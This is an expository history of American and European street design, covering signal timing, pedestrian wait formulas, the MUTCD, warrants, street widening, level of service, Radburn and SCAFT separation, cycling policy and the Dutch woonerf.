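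Carpenter (2019), in *CLE Myths First Permanent Traffic Light*, describes Cleveland's signal as the first permanent electric traffic light and the London and Salt Lake City signals as temporary. This is more defensible than calling Cleveland's the first electric traffic light, as many histories do, because that overlooks Wire's signal in Salt Lake City. Carpenter also addresses the claim that Garrett Morgan invented the Cleveland signal. Morgan's was a different device, which had three signals and dated from 1923.

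William Potts, a Detroit police officer, invented the yellow light to warn people that the signal was about to change. He could not patent it because he worked for the city. The Library of Congress (2018) dates the yellow light to 1917 and Potts's first four-way light to 1920. *Evolution of the MUTCD* (Hawkins, 1992), a traffic engineer's history, also dates Detroit's first three-colour signal to 1920.

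When Springfield, Illinois, tried traffic signals in 1924, pedestrians didn't realise the lights applied to them, according to the Sangamon County Historical Society's *First traffic signals (1924)*. The city worked with the local automobile club on a bigger system, which opened at 19 intersections in 1927 with a campaign to teach the public how to use it.

Painted lines and signs were mostly meant for drivers. Michigan had a centre line in 1911, and Detroit had a stop sign in 1915. Car clubs, towns and states put up many of the early signs, and few of them checked what their neighbours were using.

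### Timing the lights to the speed of cars

A driver who meets a series of unconnected signals may have to stop at each one. The first linked signals appeared in 1917. In February 1926, Chicago connected 49 downtown intersections to a control board in City Hall, as *New traffic signals for Chicago* (1926) reported. That system lasted about half a century, until the city installed the computer described in *Chicago's Computerized Traffic Control System* (1979).

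Coordination works by making each light turn green as a group of cars reaches it. Suppose that signals stand a distance L apart on a two-way street, and that each turns green just as its neighbours turn red. A car that leaves one signal at the start of its green should reach the next as that one turns green, which happens half a cycle later. A cycle, C, is the time a signal takes to go through all its colours once. At speed v the trip takes L/v seconds, and setting this equal to half a cycle gives:

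C = 2L/v

If the signals are a quarter of a mile apart and the target speed is 30 miles per hour, a car takes 30 seconds to get from one to the next, and the cycle is twice that, 60 seconds. The same timing works for cars going the other way.

The v in this formula is the speed of a car. Someone cycling on the same street at 15 miles per hour takes 60 seconds between signals. If each light is green for half of its cycle, this cyclist arrives just as it turns red, waits 30 seconds, and then meets another red at the next signal. Engineers could choose a different v. *Coordinated Signal Timing*, from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), describes streets where people cycling at 12 to 15 miles per hour get a run of green lights, and downtowns where the timing rewards driving at 15 to 20. The civil engineer Pierre Zannettos drew diagrams of New York's early "progressive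 system" as a model for other cities with grids. The diagrams, held by the Museum of the City of New York, base the timing on the desired speed of vehicles.

Once a city has chosen a traffic speed and a signal cycle length, it has less choice about where to put signals. Hummer (2017), in *Interchange and Grade-Separated Intersection Designs that Promote Arterial Progression*, calculates that at 30 miles per hour with a 60-second cycle, alternating signals give good two-way flow if they are between 1,056 and 1,584 feet apart. A signal loses a second of usable green for each 44 feet it is from its ideal position, so one that is 264 feet off loses 6 of its 30 seconds. Signals less than 264 feet apart can all turn green together. Between 264 and 1,056 feet, neither pattern works well.

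A pedestrian may want to cross midway between two signals a quarter of a mile apart. A new signal there would be 660 feet from each of them and would interrupt the flow of traffic, so an engineer who cares about coordination has a reason to refuse it. Without it, the pedestrian has to walk a quarter of a mile, to one of the existing signals and back, to reach the opposite curb legally at a signal.

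Engineers can avoid this conflict by controlling the two directions of traffic separately. In 1934 Chicago did this on Michigan Avenue, where pedestrians crossed half the street, waited on an island and then crossed the other half. They complained about the wait, though the city's traffic engineer said they got across sooner than before.

NPTEL's *Coordinated Traffic Signal*, an engineering course, advises choosing the signal cycle based on the distance between signals and the speed of the cars, and warns that these choices can determine the quality of traffic flow for decades. The timing is easy to change, but the intersections are hard to move, and their positions limit which timings will work.

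### How long pedestrians wait

National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022) gives the standard formula for the average wait at a signal with fixed timing. If people have g seconds in each cycle in which they may start to cross, and they arrive at random, then:

average wait = (C − g)² / 2C

A fraction (C − g)/C of people arrive when they may not start crossing, and they wait (C − g)/2 seconds on average. Multiplying the two gives the formula for the average wait for everyone. With a 90-second cycle and 20 seconds of walk time, 78 percent of people wait, for 35 seconds on average. The average for everyone, including those who do not wait, is about 27 seconds.

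Shorter cycles reduce the wait to cross, but coordinating signals can require longer ones. If the city in the earlier example slows its green wave from 30 miles per hour to 20, with signals still a quarter of a mile apart, the cycle has to grow from 60 seconds to 90. Even if the walk time grows in proportion, from 20 seconds to 30, the average wait rises from about 13 seconds to 20, although the slower traffic makes crossing safer. One-way streets avoid this problem because each signal only has to turn green L/v seconds after the one before it, whatever the length of the cycle.

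Pedestrians who wait too long at a signal tend to cross against it. The National Safety Council's pedestrian committee reported in 1937 that long signal cycles encouraged disobedience, and that this had been a large factor in shortening them. The Federal Highway Administration's *Capacity Analysis of Pedestrian and Bicycle Facilities* rates the likelihood of crossing against the light as low when the average wait is under 10 seconds and very high when it is over 60.

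Some cities now limit how long pedestrians wait at signals. The City of Cambridge's *Traffic Signals* commits the city to an average wait of no more than 40 seconds and, where possible, cycles of no more than 90 seconds. The wait limit is not very demanding, because a signal with a 90-second cycle could meet it with only 6 seconds of walk time.

Pedestrian signals came later than signals for drivers. The Federal Highway Administration's *Where was the First Walk/Don't Walk Sign Installed?* dates the earliest signs to between 1938 and 1940 but finds no proof of which came first. Several cities had already tried giving pedestrians their own turn to cross. In a 1934 experiment in New York, John Harriss, a former police official, stopped all vehicles for 20 seconds of every 120 while people crossed in every direction. Pedestrians who obeyed would have waited about 42 seconds on average.

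By 1937 most cities had dropped the separate signal phase for pedestrians and let them walk alongside traffic going the same way. This kept cycles short for drivers and also reduced pedestrians' waits. If Harriss's signal had let people walk for 50 seconds alongside the cars, their average wait would have halved. But pedestrians now had to watch for cars turning across their path.

A signal must also give the last person enough time to finish crossing. The National Academies guide recommends planning for a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second, which about 85 percent of pedestrians can reach. At that speed, a 60-foot roadway takes about 17 seconds to cross, and two more 12-foot lanes would add about 7 seconds.

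Crossings have push buttons because pedestrians can need more time to cross than cars do. The Conversation's *How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking*, by the transport researcher David Levinson, gives the example of a side street whose cars need 6 seconds of green while a pedestrian needs 18 to cross the main road. Giving the longer time in every cycle would delay drivers on the main road even when nobody was walking, so engineers give it only when someone presses a button, which critics call a "beg button". This is a sensible way to save time where few people walk, but where many do, it makes them request a turn that drivers on the main road get automatically.

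### How two manuals became one

Early signals were confusing partly because they differed from city to city. In 1924 one New Yorker complained that the city used orange for "go" and green for "stop". Irish Americans in Syracuse insisted on having green at the top, above the red they associated with Britain.

Signs became uniform sooner. In the autumn of 1922, officials from Minnesota, Wisconsin and Indiana toured several states looking for a common system, and an association of state highway departments adopted a set of shapes the next year. The association reserved circles and octagons for the greatest dangers, which needed the fewest signs, because those shapes wasted the most metal. Signs were 24 inches across because the embossing machines could make nothing larger. Stop signs are still octagonal, though officials chose the shape partly to save metal. This path dependence is harmless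 because drivers would have learned another shape just as well.

By 1930 there were two national manuals on traffic signs. State highway officials published the first, for rural signs, in 1927. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which had also produced the model traffic ordinance, published one for cities in 1930, after surveys of more than 100 cities. The city manual also covered signals, markings and safety zones for pedestrians. Most signs were the same in both manuals, but the city manual allowed smaller ones, and its yellow stop sign had red letters instead of black.

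A joint committee of the two bodies met in 1932 and produced the first MUTCD in 1935. So many people wanted the mimeographed copies that the committee had the manual typeset in 1937. As with the model ordinance, each town that adopted the manual gave other towns more reason to do the same.

The federal government later made the manual compulsory, first in 1961 for devices on highways it helped pay for, and then on all public roads under the Highway Safety Act of 1966. The Federal Highway Administration took over the manual from the committee after the 1971 edition. States now have two years to bring their own versions into line with each new edition, according to the agency's *Part 1 General* (2023). A city needs the agency's approval to use a device that isn't in the manual.

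The devices themselves still changed. Stop signs went from yellow to red in 1954, mainly because manufacturers had developed red finishes that did not fade. The 1948 edition advised against painting lines along the edge of the road, the 1961 edition allowed them, and by 1986 revisions required them on some rural highways. Hawkins also records repeated arguments over where to use yellow paint. These changes count against a strong claim of lock-in, since a national body could revise even a sign as familiar as the stop sign. The rules for deciding where to put a device lasted longer.

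### Counting the people who are already there

A warrant is a minimum condition, usually a count of vehicles, pedestrians or crashes, that justifies installing a signal. Hawkins credits the 1935 manual with the first useful warrants. One required at least 1,000 vehicles an hour to enter the intersection for eight hours, including at least 250 from the smaller street. Others covered pedestrian numbers, accidents and coordination with nearby signals. The 1961 edition raised the traffic volumes that two of the warrants required, and the new figures were still in force three decades later.

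Warrants solved the problem of needless signals, which cost money and delay everyone. Ohio's highway department had complained that almost every "crossroad hamlet, village, and town" was putting up a signal, whether or not it was useful. With a traffic count, officials could more easily refuse a town that wanted a signal out of civic pride.

But pedestrian counts miss people who are deterred by traffic. Suppose 150 people an hour would cross at an intersection if it had a signal, but fast traffic deters 90 of them. An engineer would count only the other 60. If the warrant requires 100, the intersection gets no signal and the 90 continue to stay away. Crash counts have a similar weakness, because a dangerous crossing may have few crashes if people avoid it. Vehicle counts have less of this problem on a road that already suits drivers, because most drivers who want to use the road already do.

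This mechanism is self-reinforcing, as path dependence requires. Its size is hard to judge because an engineer would have to find out how many people are deterred from crossing. The National Academies guide says that long delays can discourage walking but gives no general figure for how many trips they prevent.

The 85th-percentile rule for speed limits has a similar effect. Engineers measure the speeds of drivers who have no slower car in front of them, find the speed that 85 percent of them do not exceed, and set the limit near it, usually rounded to a multiple of 5 miles per hour. Supporters usually argue that most drivers choose a reasonable speed for the road, few obey a limit they think is too low, and traffic is safer when everyone drives at a similar speed.

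Setting speed limits by the 85th-percentile speed gives a lot of influence to a fast minority. In an extreme case, if 84 drivers go at 35 mph and 16 go at 45, the 85th-percentile speed is 45. If drivers respond to a higher limit by going faster, the next survey will justify another increase. The measurement excludes people who live on the street or cross it on foot. NACTO recommends timing signals for a chosen target speed instead of the existing 85th-percentile speed.

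### What uniformity is worth, and what changed in 2023

The Federal Highway Administration defends uniform devices on the grounds that people recognise and react to them faster, and that police and courts interpret them in the same way. The confusion of the 1920s supports this. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the American rate of motor vehicle deaths fell by more than half between 1914 and 1930. This must be a rate per vehicle or per mile, since the number of deaths rose steeply over the period. The fall is weaker evidence for uniform devices because cars, roads and drivers also changed, so signals can account for only part of it.

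The case for uniformity is strongest for colours, shapes and meanings. It is weaker for warrants, because a driver does not need to know how many pedestrians justified a red light to stop at it. The agency answers that similar places should have similar devices so that people know what to expect. That supports having a common threshold, but not setting it at any particular level.

Streetsblog's *How Engineering Standards for Cars Endanger People Crossing the Street* (2017) objected that the manual did not require pedestrian signals even at urban crossings. It also reported a complaint from Furth, a signals expert, that engineers had standards for drivers' delay but not for pedestrians'. Methods for measuring pedestrian delay existed by then, but they did not oblige cities to act on the results.

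The agency received more than 17,000 submissions on its proposal for a new edition of the manual. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023) announced the 11th edition that December. The new edition allows cities to use flashing beacons at crosswalks without signals, green paint for cycle lanes, traffic lights for cyclists, and marked boxes where cyclists can wait ahead of cars. It changes the rules for crosswalk markings and the position of push buttons, adds a crash-based criterion for installing signals, and revises the procedure for setting speed limits. Congress had told the agency to protect people outside vehicles and update the manual every four years, and had asked for provisions on automated vehicles.

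Many of these devices came from nearly 200 experiments that the agency approved. Cities and states complained that the approval process was slow and that only a handful could afford it. The agency kept the requirement but now lets a city submit a short outline first and lets several places share one experiment.

For a city that wants to try something new, the cost of equipment seems to be a smaller obstacle than the studies and permissions. The agency put the cost of the new edition at $59.7 million over ten years, counting administration and the six revisions whose costs it could estimate at least in part. That is little for a whole country, especially as most old devices can stay until they wear out. The agency also stresses that the manual covers only devices and leaves cities free to decide the number and width of lanes and how sharply corners turn.

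## How roadways were widened and walkers and cyclists set apart, 1920 to 1970

Cities began widening roadways before most of their residents had driven a car. New York's Fifth Avenue had a 40-foot roadway between two 30-foot sidewalks. In 1908 the city started taking 7½ feet from each sidewalk, widening the roadway to 55 feet, according to the Museum of the City of New York.

*New York's Pioneer of Planning and Preservation* (2016), a study of the Manhattan borough president George McAneny, explains how the city was able to widen roadways by narrowing sidewalks. A city board had rejected the idea a few years earlier, partly because pedestrians already crowded the sidewalks. But building owners had put steps, gardens and porches on public land, and in 1906 a court ruled for the city against a bank whose columns stood on the sidewalk. The city could then make owners remove such obstructions,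 which gave pedestrians back some of the space they lost to the roadway.

McAneny took office in 1910 and widened more than 21 miles of streets in two years. Property owners on 34th Street had asked for the widening. On lower Second Avenue, where 30-foot sidewalks had room for cafés and evening strollers, churches, hospitals and charities objected, and a priest asked the city to spare a "lovers' lane". McAneny replied with pedestrian counts showing that fewer people used these sidewalks than the narrower ones in Midtown, and he called the street's layout an "inequitable distribution of space". The city's Board of Estimate voted unanimously to go ahead. The counts may well have been right, but counting people who walk past leaves out those who have stopped to talk or eat, and people valued the wide sidewalks because they had room for this.

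Cars gave cities a stronger reason to widen streets. In 1925 Boston began turning a crooked cobbled street into a 100-foot-wide thoroughfare, as Otis House's *Cambridge Street, c. 1925* records. New York cut back Park Avenue's sidewalks and planted malls in 1928–29, according to the Historic Districts Council's *Park Avenue, Manhattan*, though NYC DOT's *Park Avenue Vision Plan* dates the narrower malls to 1927. Almost a century later, the city had a good opportunity to reverse these cuts. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Unveils Design Concepts to Put the Park Back in* (2026) links plans for a greener avenue to work the transit authority must do under the roadway.

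### What twelve feet does to a crossing

In 1904, Manhattan streets 60 feet wide had a 15-foot sidewalk on each side, according to an almanac table in Stuff Nobody Cares About's *All New York City Sidewalks Are Not Created Equal*. That left a 30-foot roadway. Widening the roadway to 42 feet would cut each sidewalk to 9 feet, a loss of 40 percent, and someone walking at 3.5 feet per second would take 12 seconds to cross instead of 8.6. The American Society of Planning Officials' *Sidewalks in the Suburbs* (1957) cites a 1950 engineers' handbook that gives average walking speeds of 3.5 to 4.5 feet per second.

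Rounding the corners makes the crossing longer still. If the curb has a radius of R feet, and somebody approaches the crossing d feet in from the curb of the street they are walking along, the curb in front of them moves back by:

R − √(R² − (R − d)²)

A curb radius of 20 feet adds 7.4 feet at each end of the crossing for a person walking along the middle of a 9-foot sidewalk.

| | Original street | Widened | Widened, with rounded corners |
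|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to cross | 30 ft | 42 ft | 57 ft |
| Time at 3.5 ft per second | 8.6 s | 12 s | 16 s |
| Time at 4.5 ft per second | 6.7 s | 9.3 s | 13 s |

Drivers can also take a gentler curve faster. For the same sideways force, a turn with four times the radius allows twice the speed.

The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which later produced the model traffic ordinance, recommended designing street corners so that vehicles could turn with as little hindrance as possible. Its *Report of Committee on City Planning and Zoning* (1924) called traffic movement "the primary consideration in designing streets." The committee included planners, engineers, two union presidents and the president of the carmaker Packard. It also asked for ample sidewalks in shopping districts and refuge islands for pedestrians on wide boulevards, though it thought a city could omit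 the islands where signals controlled the traffic.

The committee also suggested narrowing little-used sidewalks on quiet business streets to make room for parking. Parked cars can easily take up all the space that a widening creates. If they occupy 8 feet along each curb, they use 16 feet of roadway, but narrowing the sidewalks in the example added only 12.

The committee recommended playgrounds that children could reach without crossing a busy street, so that they would not need to play in the roadway. A playground is much safer than traffic, but a small child can't always get to one alone as easily as to the roadway just outside the front door.

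Guard rails, footbridges and underpasses went further by moving pedestrians to crossing points that suited the traffic. Suppose a footbridge stands 18 feet above the road and has ramps that rise 1 foot in every 12. Someone pushing a pram up one ramp and down the other travels 474 feet to cross a 42-foot roadway, which takes over two minutes instead of 12 seconds at street level. An underpass 10 feet deep with the same slope takes about 80 seconds. Stairs shorten both routes for people who can climb them.

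Some experts doubted that widening would help drivers. Miller McClintock, who drafted the Los Angeles traffic ordinance, argued in a 1925 thesis that wider streets would attract more vehicles and become as congested as before, according to Streetsblog SF's *Whose Streets* (2011). The 1924 committee thought widening was futile if owners then put up bigger buildings alongside. But about half of the 116 cities and towns that answered its questionnaire believed that wider streets would overcome congestion, and about 80 percent were not worried that busy roadways might become too wide for traffic to move efficiently or for pedestrians to be safe.

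These warnings make it harder to classify the widenings as second-degree path dependence, a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. They would count as third-degree only if there was also a feasible alternative, such as giving streetcars more of the street.

### Rules for streets that did not exist yet

Widening a roadway in an old city usually meant taking somebody's land, but developers of new suburbs could make the streets as wide as the rules required. Rules for very wide streets are older than the car, according to a 1995 history by Michael Southworth and Eran Ben-Joseph, summarised in Old Urbanist's *Friday Read* (2011). From the 1930s, the federal government helped to spread a particular kind of suburban layout.

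The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) guaranteed mortgages, repaying lenders if borrowers defaulted, and developers who wanted this backing had to submit detailed plans. A federal housing conference under President Hoover had already criticised street grids, endorsed long blocks with few intersections, and suggested reserving federal mortgage finance for areas with "sound design", according to Planetizen's *How We Got Here*. The FHA's design guidelines were nominally voluntary. But according to Planetizen's *Is Franklin Roosevelt Responsible for Suburban Sprawl?*, they became the national standard in practice because states copied them for their own mortgage programmes and private lenders kept using them. The National Academies find the guidelines' influence in subdivisions built from the late 1940s to the early 1970s.

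These standards were hard to change even for people with money to gain. The Urban Land Institute, a developers' research body, suggested narrower streets in 1974 and 1990 with strong support from the home builders' association. The Maryland State Highway Administration reports that local planning boards mostly kept the conservative designs, partly because they feared substandard streets. This is better evidence of lock-in than the survival of an old curb, since the builders wanted to switch and could not do so alone. However, the boards were also responding to rising car ownership, which would have been a reason for wide streets regardless of earlier standards.

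Planners also began to classify roads by the traffic they were meant to carry. The 1924 committee wanted through traffic to keep to main thoroughfares around the edges of residential districts, with minor streets laid out to discourage it and with as few crossings as possible. This made the minor streets quieter and safer for children but the main roads harder to cross. If five parallel streets each carry 300 vehicles an hour, or one every 12 seconds on average, someone who needs 8.6 seconds to cross a 30-foot roadway will often find a long enough gap. If one road carries all 1,500 vehicles, one passes every 2.4 seconds on average, and the road is probably wider.

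Many new suburbs had no sidewalks, although in 1952 the federal Housing and Home Finance Agency, the FHA's parent body, recommended them even for country homes. Greenwich, Connecticut, did not require them in zones with lots of 12,000 square feet or more, and Washtenaw County, Michigan, did not require them on quarter-acre lots. One well-known builder argued that sidewalks encouraged children to play in the street. The National Safety Council disagreed, but admitted that it had no good accident data comparing areas with and without sidewalks.

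The American Society of Planning Officials proposed that a suburb could do without sidewalks if houses were so far from schools and shops that people had to drive. This was reasonable for a single subdivision, but each subdivision built this way gave the builders of the next school or shop a reason to expect visitors to come by car. An engineers' table from the period justified a sidewalk once 100 or 150 pedestrians a day used the road. Like the signal warrants, this test left out people who stayed away because there was nowhere to walk.

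Minimum parking requirements, which became common in American zoning codes after the Second World War, had a similar effect. They require developers to provide a minimum number of parking spaces with each building. Suppose a code requires four spaces for every 1,000 square feet of shop, and each space takes up 300 square feet, including its share of the access lanes. A single-storey shop of 10,000 square feet then needs 12,000 square feet of parking. If every shop does the same, they take up more than twice as much land, so fewer customers live within walking distance and more of them need parking.

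### Grading roads by what drivers experience

The *Highway Capacity Manual* of 1950 gave American engineers a common method for estimating how much traffic a road could carry. Kittelson's *Historical Overview of the Committee on Highway Capacity and Quality of Service* recounts that O. K. Normann of the federal Bureau of Public Roads did much of the research. Congested multilane highways were so rare that Normann could not observe one, so he timed cars on quieter roads. He found that the closer together two cars were, the more similar their speeds, and that the difference disappeared when they were about two seconds apart, at around 35 miles per hour. At a headway (the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next) of two seconds, each lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour.

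The 1965 edition added level of service, a grade from A to F. Five federal employees worked out the thresholds, starting from freeways. Grade E stood for the most traffic a road could carry under its existing conditions, and C for the most it could carry without unreasonable delay, danger or restriction to drivers. The team added A because the chief engineer of the New Jersey Turnpike wanted a higher standard for drivers who paid tolls. They added F as an afterthought to cover everything worse than E.

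State highway departments use the grades as design targets. The National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025) lists several states that aim for at least a D in cities and a C in rural areas. Missouri typically applies its targets to the traffic levels forecast for 20 years ahead. Engineers in Illinois may build an interchange if an ordinary intersection would get an E or F in the design year.

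A grade that counts only vehicles favours widening because it includes the benefit but omits much of the harm. Suppose that widening an intersection saves 800 drivers an hour 10 seconds each, but delays 1,000 pedestrians an hour by 12 seconds each because the roadway is wider and the signal cycle longer. Each hour, drivers save 8,000 seconds in total and pedestrians lose 12,000, yet the grade improves because it is based on average vehicle delay.

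California used the same kind of grade to assess new development. The California Governor's Office of Planning and Research explained that the usual way to reduce the extra delay was to widen the road or enlarge the intersection, which could increase driving and discourage other ways of travelling. If the extra driving lowers the grade again, the road qualifies for another widening, much as McClintock had predicted.

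A city that uses level of service does not have to widen every busy road. It can accept a D and some congestion, and engineers can sometimes improve a grade by retiming the signals. Engineers also prepared chapters on pedestrians and bicycles for the 1985 edition of the manual, but later methods for grading walking gave odd results. *HCM Bicycle and Pedestrian Level of Service the Ultimate White Paper* (2014) found that an extra minute of waiting at an intersection lowered the intersection's pedestrian score by only 5 percent of one grade. Along a street, filling the curb with parked cars improved the pedestrian score more than paving a sidewalk did.

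### Separate networks for people and cars

Some planners wanted to separate people and cars completely. Radburn, New Jersey, which opened in 1929, became the model. Its designers, Clarence Stein and Henry Wright, put houses around short dead-end streets inside large blocks without through traffic. Cars reached each house from one side. On the other side, paths led through a shared park and under a main road, so a child could walk to school without crossing a busy street. The Depression halted construction when only a small part of the town was finished, but the federal government built three more towns with similar plans.

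The design depends on the footpaths. Two houses that back onto each other from neighbouring dead ends may be only 100 feet apart. Without a path between them, someone might have to walk 500 feet down one street, 300 feet along the main road and 500 feet up the other street, which is 13 times as far. A developer who copied the dead ends but left out the paths to save money would lose most of the benefit for pedestrians while keeping it for drivers.

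*Traffic in Towns*, a 1963 report to the British government by a team under the planner Colin Buchanan, applied similar ideas to existing towns. It proposed "environmental areas", where traffic would be limited to protect the quality of the surroundings, and a network of larger roads to carry the rest. A town could accept fewer cars, or pay to rebuild itself so that more could enter without spoiling these areas. Rebuilding might include urban motorways and raised decks for pedestrians.

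Sweden adopted separation as national guidance in 1968. The SCAFT guidelines, named after a research group at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, had five principles, which *Stads- och trafikplaneringens paradigm* (2004), a Chalmers doctoral thesis, sets out. Planners should:

- choose locations for activities with traffic in mind
- separate different kinds of traffic
- give each road a distinct function
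- make roads clear, simple and uniform
- group homes into neighbourhood units

The safety argument for separating walkers from cars is strong in principle, because a driver cannot hit a child whose path never meets the road, however careless either of them is. Young children had the most to gain. Among American children aged five to nine who were insured by one large company and died in motor vehicle accidents in 1953–55, almost three-quarters were pedestrians.

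It is harder to say how much safer the new districts were. In *Uppföljning av riktlinjer scaft 1968*, Gunnarsson, Markstedt and Norman (1973) studied accidents in new housing districts in Gothenburg from 1969 to 1972. They concluded that physical layout was the main influence on safety, and that layout mistakes probably explained many of the accidents. But they compared separated districts only with one another, so the study cannot show whether those districts were safer than ordinary streets where cars drove slowly.

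They also modelled accidents as a function of the distance vehicles travelled. This matters because, according to the 2004 thesis, branching road networks make trips longer than grids do. If separation cut accidents per mile by 30 percent but increased driving by 20 percent, total accidents would fall by only 16 percent.

The thesis found weak scientific evidence for the SCAFT principles and traced them largely to the architect Le Corbusier's idea of the modern city. It also disputed the guidelines' assumption that clear, simple roads could be both fast and safe, because higher speeds leave less time to correct an error and make the consequences worse. Pedestrians and cyclists also often want to cross main streets, but the guidelines were meant to keep them on local ones.

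Paths away from traffic, such as those behind houses or through underpasses, can be deserted at night. The writer Jane Jacobs argued in 1961 that people are safer on streets where others are around to see them. Cyclists and pedestrians also often had to share the separate paths, which Svensson, Jonsson and Hydén, in *Separation Between Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, describe as a safety problem for people walking and a mobility problem for people cycling.

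### Cyclists and the right to the road

Cyclists had helped to create the roads that cars took over. From the 1880s, the League of American Wheelmen, which dissolved in 1955, campaigned for better roads as part of the Good Roads movement. In the 1890s, cyclists in some American counties also paid for sidepaths, narrow tracks beside roads that were too rough to ride on. Smoother roads later reduced the need for sidepaths, but cyclists soon had to share those roads with cars.

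Between the wars, cyclists in Britain still outnumbered motorists, by twelve million to two million in 1939, according to TransportXtra's *Research identifies lost cycleways from pre war road building era*, and officials worried that so many bicycles would make cars less useful. The first separate cycle track opened beside Western Avenue in London in 1934. The Ministry of Transport then paid local authorities to build more than 100 tracks modelled on Dutch ones, many of them 9 feet wide.

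The transport minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, admitted in *HC Deb 13 March 1935 vol 299 cc399-400W* (1935) that he had not consulted the Cyclists' Touring Club, which opposed the cycle tracks. Many cyclists feared that they would lose their right to use the road if they accepted the tracks, but The Spectator (1934) found it very hard to believe that a minister would ban cyclists from roads that had no track. Hore-Belisha said that using the tracks was optional. By September 1935 an official census had found that 96% of cyclists on Western Avenue used the track, and The Spectator (1935) concluded that cyclists had more sense than the officials who claimed to represent them.

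The census showed that riders liked this track, but left open whether they would keep the right to use the road. Hansard records that in May 1937 a member of Parliament asked the government to discourage the "misuse" of main roads by cyclists where tracks existed. Oxford's council later planned to make cyclists use a path beside its eastern bypass, and the club objected. The clubs' fears had some basis, though the tracks were voluntary when they opened.

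*‘Resistance was futile!’ Cycling’s discourses of resistance to UK automobile modernism 1950–1970* follows the argument through the club's magazine. A 1955 editorial said cyclists would welcome well-built lanes that let them ride without interruption. Existing paths tended to end at junctions, so cyclists had to rejoin the traffic where it was most complicated. The new town of Stevenage solved this by building underpasses for its cycleways. The club supported cycleways like these in every new town, but still insisted on the right to use all roads except motorways.

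Cycling's share of miles travelled in Britain fell from 37 percent in 1949 to 1.6 percent in 1973. Buchanan's team mostly left bicycles out of its report, though it mentioned jetpacks and moving walkways. The resistance study suggests that planners assumed cycling would disappear and so designed streets that made this more likely. But car ownership tripled between 1949 and 1961, and many people would probably have switched to driving even if the streets had suited bicycles better.

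In the 1970s John Forester, a Californian engineer, developed the case against separate tracks into an approach called vehicular cycling. He held that cyclists were safest when they behaved as drivers of vehicles and other drivers treated them that way. Turning drivers are already looking at the traffic lane, but a cyclist on a sidepath may reach the junction from a direction they don't expect. This is a good objection to a path that crosses every side road at street level, but a much weaker one where cyclists have an underpass or their own signal, as they do on many routes in the Netherlands.

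Vehicular cycling also suits confident adults far better than children or nervous riders. British cycling groups did not effectively challenge it on these grounds until the 2000s. One likely reason is that the clubs spoke for people who still cycled, and by then many of those who disliked riding among cars had given up.

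## Places that changed course after 1970, and what it cost them

In the 1960s the Netherlands was catching up with its neighbours in car ownership. Car sales rose from 182,000 in 1963 to 430,000 in 1973, and national and provincial governments built hundreds of kilometres of motorway. In *Cycling Pathways*, a history of Dutch cycling policy, Dekker (2022) quotes a city traffic planner who admitted in 1964 that "maybe we have forgotten about cyclists a little". Twenty years later, Dutch children could legally play in thousands of roadways, and cities were taking space from cars and giving it to bicycles. If cars had locked in street design, this change should have been very expensive or left much of the city as it was.

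### The campaign against child deaths

Traffic killed about 3,300 people in the Netherlands in 1971, a record, and about 500 of them were children, according to Streetsblog's *The Origins of Holland's Stop Murdering Children Street Safety Movement* (2013). Road accidents had injured 8,614 children in 1970, three-quarters of them while walking or cycling. Streetsblog's *How Children Demanding Play Streets Changed Amsterdam* (2013) puts the Dutch road death rate in the 1970s at 20 percent above the American rate.

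Dutch children usually cycled to school, often along main roads with no separate path. Parents had protested locally about this for years. In 1963, after a driver killed a twelve-year-old at a crossroads near Rotterdam, parents there kept their children at home. In 1970, 400 children blocked Hilversum's ring road to demand a cycle path to their school. Children in De Pijp, a crowded part of Amsterdam, campaigned for a car-free street to play in, and the city created several play streets in 1972.

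The journalist Vic Langenhoff, whose six-year-old daughter had died in an accident in 1971, named the movement in a September 1972 article headed "Stop de Kindermoord" (stop the child murder). L. Rutgers-Naaijkens, a mother in Eindhoven who was campaigning for safe routes to school, had approached him about the problem. They and other parents formed a group, which became official in March 1973. They used the word "murder" because the government knew how many children would die each year and accepted it, not because they thought drivers killed on purpose. Local officials did not always welcome the campaigners. When Rutgers-Naaijkens asked for accident data, officials wanted to test her knowledge of traffic first.

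American safety campaigns in the 1920s had taught children to keep out of the roadway. Stop de Kindermoord argued that children would play in the street whatever they were told. Tsubohara's *Reviving the Social Functions of Streets* quotes one member's conclusion that "the street must be designed differently". The group accused the established road safety association of treating only the symptoms. The association had a staff of 85 and an annual government grant of 4 million guilders. In October 1972 Stop de Kindermoord sent parliament a list of demands in three stages. First, police would guard crossings, and children without a safe route would get free school buses. Separate paths and speed bumps would follow, and eventually every municipality would have a connected network for walking and cycling. The group wanted the money to come from the motorway budget.

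The oil crisis, which began a year later, helped the campaigners by bringing car-free Sundays and making people more aware of the environmental damage from driving. But it is a poor explanation on its own, because it also hit other Western countries that changed their streets far less. Dekker gives more weight to the number of Dutch people who still cycled and to a political tradition of bargaining with pressure groups. Members of parliament received the protesters, who were also able to present their case at the prime minister's home when they cycled there.

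### A street where walkers come first

The planner Niek de Boer introduced the word *woonerf*, literally "residential yard", in 1965 and used it for play areas in a new district of Emmen that kept cars and children apart, much as Radburn had. The version that spread came from Delft and mixed them. From 1970, a team led by the designer Joost Váhl put humps, trees and bollards in residential streets, staggered the parking so that cars had to zigzag, and removed the division between sidewalk and roadway. Váhl wanted these streets to look dangerous so that drivers and pedestrians would watch each other.

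K. Havinga, the head of Delft's public works department, had two practical objections to separation. It needed more space than nearly all existing districts had, and many children in separated districts played in garage courts and on access roads anyway. The second objection weakens the case for relying on separate paths to keep children safe.

Delft had converted nearly eighty streets by the mid-1970s, but the law still allowed cars to drive at 50 km/h on them and favoured the driver if a car hit someone. Under national rules that took effect on September 15, 1976, pedestrians could use the full width of the road in a woonerf, children could play on it, and drivers could go no faster than walking pace. To put up the official sign, a municipality had to meet fourteen design requirements. One required a measure to slow cars at least every 50 metres, because a 1970 study had found that most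 drivers speed up noticeably after about that distance on a clear, straight road.

The number of woonerven grew from 1,691 in 1980 to 6,612 in 1992, but about three-quarters were in new towns, where planners could include them from the start. In older districts, Stop de Kindermoord estimated that a woonerf would cost at least 25 to 35 percent more than repaving the street, a modest premium if the city had to repave anyway. Parking was a bigger obstacle. The new layout usually had fewer spaces than parallel parking along both curbs, and the rules required the municipality to replace some of the lost spaces nearby, if necessary by building a garage.

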